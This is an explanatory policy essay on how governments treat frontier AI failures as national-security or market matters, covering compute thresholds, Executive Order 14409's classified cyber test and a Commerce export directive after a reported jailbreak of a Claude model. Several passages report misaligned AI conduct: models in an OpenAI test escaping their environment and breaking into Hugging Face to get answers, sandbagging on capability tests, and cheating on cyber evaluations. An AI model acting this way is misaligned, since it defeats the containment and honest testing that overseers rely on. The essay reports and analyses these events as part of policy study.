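# When governments treat the failures of frontier AI models as national security matters

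## What can go wrong with a frontier model, and two ways a government can respond

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions or operating a computer, whereas older AI programs mostly did one job each. The best-known frontier models of 2026 are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, similarly defines frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced systems of the day. Under this definition, a model at the frontier this year will be ordinary fairly soon, so anyone drafting a law about frontier models has to find a fixed way to identify them even as the most advanced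 systems change.

In pre-training, a model learns patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. In post-training, the developer refines the model's behaviour, partly by rewarding good answers. The result is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run or copy the model. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so the developer learns much of what it can do by testing it, and may sometimes discover a capability late.

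When a frontier model fails, a government can treat the failure as a product safety problem, like a car with bad brakes, or as a threat to national security. That choice determines which officials act, how much the public learns and how easily the company can contest the outcome. The choice does not follow automatically from the failure, partly because "failure" covers at least three different things.

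### Capability, safeguard failure and misaligned conduct

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause grave harm, whether or not it ever does. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* describes how Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. By Anthropic's account, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, though it had not malfunctioned. The same skill that lets an attacker break into a hospital's network lets the hospital's staff find and fix the flaw, and Anthropic gave some operators of critical infrastructure access for that purpose.

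Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and put filters around them. A safeguard failure occurs when a person gets the model to help with such a request anyway, using a method called a jailbreak. In June 2026 Amazon's researchers reportedly found a jailbreak for two of Anthropic's models, and the US Commerce Department responded with an export-licence requirement. Rasser (2026) recounts the episode in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

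Misaligned conduct occurs when a model acts against the intentions of its developer or user without anyone directing it to. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get the test answers, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026).

It is practical to distinguish these three problems because they have different remedies. If the problem is a capability, the useful decision is who gets access to the model. A jailbreak calls for a better filter, and perhaps a pause while engineers build one. Misaligned conduct calls for containment, monitoring and retraining. Restricting who can use the model doesn't address it, because no customer was involved. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish what a system can do from its propensity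 to do it, and argue that people would lose control of a model only if it had both the capability and the propensity.

Hacking, the most common worry about frontier models, can fall under any of the three headings. A model's hacking skill is a capability. If a criminal gets the model to use it, that is a safeguard failure. The Hugging Face break-in was misaligned conduct that used the very skill OpenAI was trying to measure.

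Autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human help, is primarily a capability, and Bengio and colleagues list it as one. It would also be misaligned conduct if the model did it unasked, but not if a user had tricked the model into it. The copies might be just as hard to switch off in either case.

Deceptive behaviour is mostly a matter of conduct, but it also makes it harder to measure everything else accurately. One form is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. A government that uses test scores to find dangerous capabilities therefore depends, to some extent, on models not sandbagging.

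Loss of control, in which a model operates outside anyone's effective control, is an outcome rather than a fourth kind of failure. Misaligned conduct can lead to it, but a person could also set a model loose on purpose. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems could not yet cause it, but their evidence dated from before December 2025, months before the Hugging Face break-in.

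### Market measures and security measures

A market measure treats a failure as harm to customers, third parties or competition, and ordinary regulators and courts enforce it. Product-safety rules set conditions that a product must meet. Consumer-protection law punishes a company for deceiving or mistreating its users. Liability lets an injured person sue for damages, and the threat of a lawsuit is supposed to make the company careful beforehand. Mandatory reporting requires the company to tell a regulator when something has gone wrong.

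Car crash tests are a familiar example. In the United States, a federal agency crashes new cars into barriers and publishes the ratings, so buyers, rivals and journalists all see the same results. If a defect turns up later, the agency can order a recall, which the manufacturer can challenge in court.

A security measure rests on national security, defence or export-control powers. Three kinds matter most for AI:

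- An export control makes a company get a licence before it supplies a named item to foreigners.
- Classified testing puts the measurement of a model in the hands of a security agency, which keeps the method secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a test of this kind for models with advanced hacking ability. The order's own justification, which DLA Piper (2026) quotes, is that such abilities "introduce new national security considerations".
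- A procurement ban stops government departments, and sometimes their contractors, from using a company's products. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and Rasser traces the label to the company's attempt to limit how customers in government could use its models. No model had failed.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a comparison with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty countries on exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. These goods include sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics. A manufacturer may need a licence to sell a laser abroad even if every laser it makes works perfectly, because a working laser may be dangerous in the wrong hands. Crash tests, by contrast, exist because a car may hurt people when it fails.

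Security measures seem to suit dangerous capabilities, and market measures seem to suit safeguard failures, which resemble product defects. Governments have not kept to this division. The June 2026 licence requirement, for example, was a security measure that responded to a reported jailbreak. Neither approach suits misaligned conduct well. Such conduct resembles a defect, but it can happen before the developer has sold anything. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and CNAS notes that no part of the US government oversees what companies' internal models can do. Export controls have a similar limitation, because a model can do damage without being exported.

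The two labels distinguish measures by the legal power behind them, not by their severity. The review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, whereas a liability judgment is a court order. Each legal power also comes with its own customary practices of secrecy and deference.

### Four questions for any instrument

A statute, an executive order and a letter to one company are hard to compare directly. Four questions make it easier.

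1. What triggers it? The trigger may be a property of the model, such as a test score or the amount of computing that went into it. It may be an event, such as a death or a break-in. Or it may be an official's judgement about a single company. Sometimes outsiders cannot tell: Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, observed in October that the Trump administration had not published its framework for frontier models, which left open which models it covers.
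2. Who decides? Members of Congress have given three different answers in their recent bills, which Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, set side by side. One would let the Secretary of Homeland Security slow or halt a frontier model. Another would put a "kill switch" in private hands. A third, the FRONTIER Act, would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors, on the argument that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".
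3. What must the developer do? The duties run from publishing a document, through reporting incidents and handing over a model for testing, to withdrawing a product from everyone who uses it.
4. Who can challenge the decision? A company can contest a rule only if it knows what the rule is. Under Executive Order 14409 the criteria are secret, so developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them, and the public gets no chance to comment on them, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out.

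The last question covers more than lawsuits. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* asks who gets to learn the results of the government's evaluations, which may matter more to a customer or a neighbouring country than the right to appeal.

### Rules that sit between the two

Some rules address mass-casualty dangers, traditionally the business of security agencies, through ordinary regulators. The EU AI Act places duties on developers whose models carry "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. This includes harm to public health, public security and fundamental rights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophes on the scale of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and AEI's *Regulating the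 Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Just Security objects that California's and New York's laws don't let regulators halt the release of a dangerous model.

These hybrids exist partly because legislators' jurisdiction is limited. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and no US state can run an export-control system. Legislators in Brussels or Sacramento who worry about an AI-assisted epidemic therefore have to use the powers they have, which are mostly over companies and markets.

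Others would deliberately combine the two responses. The policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have defence and intelligence agencies join civilian ones in setting hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle pathogens. It would also place examiners inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. The plan would treat the danger as a security matter, but much of the daily enforcement would resemble financial regulation.

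### Training compute as a threshold

Several of these instruments, of both kinds, start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute measures the total work done, not the speed of the machine. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take roughly 1,000 such chips running for a year, and 10²⁶ would take 10,000. Real training runs need more because chips rarely work at full speed.

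The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, set a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶, for required reports to the government. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export-control rule of January 2025 that the next administration abandoned, was an outright security measure and also used 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes that figure as the framework's threshold for a "controlled model".

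Heim and Koessler give mainly practical reasons for counting the operations used to train a model, even though the worry is about what the model can do. Models with more training compute have tended to be more capable. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, long before anyone could test the model, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Because compute costs money, a threshold also spares small companies. But Heim and Koessler defend the threshold only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. They think tests of the model itself should normally determine which precautions the developer must take.

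Training compute has become less useful even as a filter, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing, and a model can make up for less training by doing more work each time someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations but needs only 10²⁴ if the model reasons at greater length or makes repeated attempts. Neither the EU Act's threshold nor the one in Biden's order counted the computing a model does in use.

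There is also a dispute over what to include in the total. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, arguing that later refinement usually added only about 1 per cent. The EU Act's preamble also includes post-training. Including it now looks like the better choice because, according to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use.

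The best evidence of how much a compute threshold can miss comes from a developer, Anthropic. Jared Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That count includes post-training, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A law with 10²⁶ as its only test would therefore miss models that matter, though it might still catch the company's very strongest, since Kaplan said only "most". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, went further and said that reliance on 10²⁶ had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers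 to 10²⁵, the EU's number, although it expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors.

A lower threshold also has a drawback. Kumar and Manning estimated in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and many of those will be far behind the frontier. A regulator would need another way to sort them, such as testing what each one can do.

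## Hacking ability and the classified US test for frontier models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and voluntarily limited access to selected organisations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Eight weeks later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made the US National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for measuring that skill. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks. Other kinds of AI failure had no federal security process of their own.

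The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Mythos Preview independently. The main test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network was weakly protected and had nobody defending it, so the institute concluded only that the model could attack small, vulnerable networks once someone had given it access.

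Anthropic's restriction could keep this ability scarce only until another company had it, which took weeks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete an attack of this kind, and the institute increasingly sees hacking skill as a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work. If that is right, a company that trains a model to program better will usually make it better at hacking too, even without intending to.

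According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the new models prompted the order, a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything likely to slow AI down. Hacking probably came first for other reasons too. It is easier to test than most dangers, because testers can check whether a model gets into a practice network, whereas nobody can safely run the equivalent test for an epidemic. The government also already had an agency with the expertise and secure facilities. Finally, the government wanted to use the skill itself. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum described by the Congressional Research Service directed security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals".

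### How evaluators measure hacking ability

The simplest tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each exercise tests a single skill. A cyber range is a more demanding test that simulates a whole network, in which the model must plan an attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails.

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the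 design. In earlier ranges, the designers left a weak route for models to find. They left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover a way in that the designers didn't know about.

Three OpenAI models attempted it:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

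An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several qualifications to these results. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended. The models had no login credentials, but in effect they began as attackers who already had a foothold, so the test is weaker evidence of their ability to break in from outside. No security team was watching, and the network was smaller than most companies' networks. However, the institute regards the result as a minimum, because a model that passes a test might also have passed a harder one.

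*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports clearer limits to the model's hacking ability. Its challenges use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of those rated "Hard", up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

OpenAI has published its own threshold. It rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can either develop working attacks without human help on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI restated these conditions in August from its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It rated both Astra models Critical, and the UK institute considers that Zero Energy supports the rating, particularly on the second condition.

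Any government that wants such a threshold will face at least three difficulties. First, tests go out of date. The institute expected Zero Energy to remain challenging for some time, but two models solved it the first time it was used. The institute also tracks the length of the hacking tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, the institute's estimate had been 8 months.

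The score also depends on the tester's budget, since a model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a larger one. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions. A threshold therefore needs to specify a budget as well as a task. Models also sometimes cheat. In July the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read a run's records before trusting its score.

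### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Much of the three-page order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns cyber defence. Section 2 requires agencies to strengthen their own networks. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse through which companies and government can share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including "covered frontier models" where appropriate. Section 3 makes these same models subject to government review, so the government wants defenders to have models that it also treats as possibly dangerous.

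Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The testing process was to include a threshold above which a model counts as covered.

The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording is slightly ambiguous, because the order directs the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could refer to the threshold alone. Most commentators take it to include the verdict on each model too. Either way, an intelligence agency has the role that a civilian standards body might have had. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already had agreements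 with Anthropic and OpenAI to examine their models before release, is only consulted.

A developer that takes part would go through roughly these steps:

1. While a model is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it meets the threshold.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days. The terms must protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against leaks.
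3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model to those partners.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public could wait much longer than a month or barely longer.

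Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The order contains no penalty for not taking part. It gives nobody the power to delay a release or require a fix, even if the government's tests turn up something alarming, and it doesn't specify what officials would do in that case.

Companies may still feel some pressure to join. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the standard by which everyone is judged. Developers also know that the government has other powers, because the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in the same month as the order. Some critics call the arrangement de facto licensing.

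### The May draft and the order of 2023

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR Group, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the two texts. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in industry had pushed for 14, and the signed order set the limit at 30. The only other notable change added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted.

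Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry in what was otherwise "practically the same document". That seems fair as to structure, since the government still sets the threshold and helps choose the partners. The shorter window matters more for testing. The median Zero Energy run took GPT-6.2 Astra less than a day, so 30 days allows plenty of runs on an existing range. But if the model solves every range the government has, 30 days leaves little time to build a new one, which took the UK institute five months.

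The order also differs from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Biden's order set its reporting threshold as a published number of training operations, so a company could work out for itself whether it had to report. Under the 2026 order, participation is optional and the threshold is secret. The new threshold is based on what a model can do, so a model that took comparatively little training would still qualify if it was good enough at hacking.

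The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift between the two orders, from AI safety, which includes whether models act in line with human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks. The later order is therefore narrower in scope, as well as less strict.

### What a cyber threshold leaves out

The benchmark in section 3 concerns only cyber capability. A model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a biological weapon, copy itself to other computers or deceive its developers. It might be covered if it were also an excellent hacker, which may often be the case because hacking skill seems to come with general ability. But the government would then have tested the model for one danger and learned little about the others.

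Even on hacking, the order covers what a model can do and who gets it first. It does not address misaligned conduct such as the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. A developer can ask the NSA about a model during development, but the order has no rule for how a company should contain a model it uses internally. The 30-day period also depends on a planned release to partners, and a company that keeps a model for internal use may never plan one.

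The Congressional Research Service says the test could also miss risky models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also says that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems would create an attractive target for thieves.

### The unpublished framework

An official told reporters that the White House had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went over the framework with staff from several technology companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the text and would share the details only with participating companies.

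Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the August meetings described a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework apparently does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". "National security risks" also sounds broader than the order's cyber threshold, though without the framework's text it is impossible to tell whether the difference matters.

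"Closed-source" excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed this exemption to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are less capable than the best closed ones. A Chinese company would also be unlikely to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, so the exemption may partly reflect the limits of a voluntary scheme.

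Open models are still a considerable gap in the test. The NSA can download an open model and test it on the day of release, but by then everyone else can download it too, and nobody can recall it. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model with equal hacking ability would arrive between August and November 2026. The institute cautioned that its finding does not predict whether open models will reproduce the more recent jumps in ability, so these dates are only a rough guide.

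In late August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director hoped for access to every model but did not say which companies were taking part.

### Objections, and the case for secrecy

In a letter on 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress. They argued that the public cannot hold officials to account for a process it cannot see, and that Congress needs the text while it writes its own AI legislation. They also objected that a framework known only to the largest companies gives them an advantage and may help them shape the rules in their favour.

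Some evidence supports the complaint about advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were generally absent from the August preview. A small company planning its first very capable model doesn't know what it would be agreeing to, whereas its biggest rivals helped to revise the draft. Being a trusted partner could also be worth a lot commercially, and the order gives no criteria for choosing partners. The letter's claim that the framework gives the government power to "deny or restrict access for the general public" is harder to support. The order grants no such power, although an unpublished document might contain terms that have that effect in practice.

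The Federation of American Scientists has a more technical concern, that no outsider can catch a mistake because, on its reading, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and staff who can work with secret material, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. This would probably catch technical errors, but it would do less about institutional bias, because several of these centres work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

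There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the process secret. If the test questions were public, a developer could train a model to do well on them, or to fall just short of the threshold. Foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks the United States worries about most and, perhaps, which ones it can't yet detect. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and the order calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. The coalition concedes in its letter that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

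These reasons apply strongly to the test and the threshold but only weakly to the rest. It is hard to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing how a company applies, who may read the results or what qualifies a hospital as a trusted partner. British practice suggests that a government can be more open even about testing. The UK institute published the design of Zero Energy, the success rates, the costs and its own setup error, so outsiders could judge the result. The comparison is imperfect because the institute was reporting research, not deciding which models fall under a set of rules. Still, a general appeal to security does not explain why the White House has withheld the procedure as well as the test.

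The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open, and there is no sign that it was released by early December. One was whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Any such ban cannot be absolute, because the UK institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it. It is unclear whether OpenAI needed the US government's permission, and the answer may be in a document that only the participants can read.

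## Export controls, from chips to access to a model

Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. The department relied on export-control law, which until then had affected AI mainly by limiting sales of advanced chips to China.

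### How US export control works

The main US statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It covers dual-use items and, unlike earlier export statutes, has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers it through the Export Administration Regulations. These apply to physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the blueprints for a machine tool.

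BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a classification number that helps determine which destinations require a licence. A company applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application.

Under US law, an export can happen without anything leaving the country. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to an engineer on a temporary visa, the release counts as an export to the engineer's home country, and the company may need a licence. The rule doesn't apply to releases to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

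BIS usually changes its rules by publishing them, but it can act faster by sending one company a private "is-informed" letter, which requires a licence for a named item and takes effect at once. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, and a broader public rule often follows. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters don't need sign-off from the other departments, S&P Global (2026) reported.

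### From chips to weights

Chips suit export control fairly well. They are physical, a frontier developer needs thousands of them, and few companies can make the best ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it recently allowed limited exports of one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that Beijing then discouraged its AI companies from buying the H200, to build demand for Chinese chips. Enforcement has also been uneven. S&P Global reported in July that BIS had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, while asking Congress for a 147 per cent increase in its enforcement budget.

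The AI Diffusion Framework (or AI Diffusion Rule) of January 2025 extended the controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, under their own classification number, 4E091. It exempted open-weight models because nobody can control the spread of a file that anyone may already have downloaded, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

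The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as unenforced. Either way, BIS was not enforcing any general control on model weights in June 2026, when Commerce went further and tried to control the use of a model.

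### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it for cyber defence. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

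Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In a statement on 12 June, Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

A request like that can count as a jailbreak because Anthropic had set the classifiers to block clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and many that were probably harmless. It accepted many wrongful refusals so that it would miss fewer real attacks. Anthropic says the Amazon technique got only probably harmless requests past the classifiers, and that the model was doing routine defensive work.

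The administration saw the matter differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the concern to the White House. Kessler would not confirm this to Congress and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

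Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model to any foreign national anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. He cited a risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

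Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. People sign up for a cloud service with an email address, and no one asks their nationality. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a business that had built Fable 5 into its own software might also be giving foreign employees access.

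Over the following days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's engineers negotiated with Commerce Department officials. Lutnick ended the dispute with two more letters.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, stayed under the full restriction. This makes more sense if the worry is who can use the model rather than raw capability, since Fable 5 was open to the public and Mythos 5 went only to organisations the government knew.

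On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Lutnick recorded in exchange:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

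Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks these commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the directive, points out that Lutnick gave no criteria for reimposing it and no right to a hearing or an appeal. By September, relations between Commerce and Anthropic had recovered, at least in public, and Lutnick said "They've done what we asked" in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

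### How serious was the jailbreak?

When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop an attacker from getting what the Amazon technique had made available.

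The company being punished ran those tests, so the results should be read with some caution, but Commerce has not published a rival analysis. Kessler told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, was responsible for assessing the risk. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have reached that view and still seen a risk, because strong safeguards can have a hole. It would help to know what CAISI advised before 12 June.

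Anthropic responded by adding a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often, which is a real drawback if the original technique was as trivial as Anthropic maintains.

Much of the dispute arose because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score four things: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score near the bottom on the first measure. Anthropic designed that measure after the dispute, but it is sensible, because a government deciding whether to withdraw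 a product would want to know whether doing so would remove the danger.

A safeguard failure combined with foreign access triggered the directive. Nobody alleged that Fable 5 had acted against its users' or developer's wishes. Export-control law barely addressed the jailbreak itself. The directive would not have covered an American who used the technique, and it did not stop Americans from forwarding the model's answers abroad, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out.

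### The legal basis

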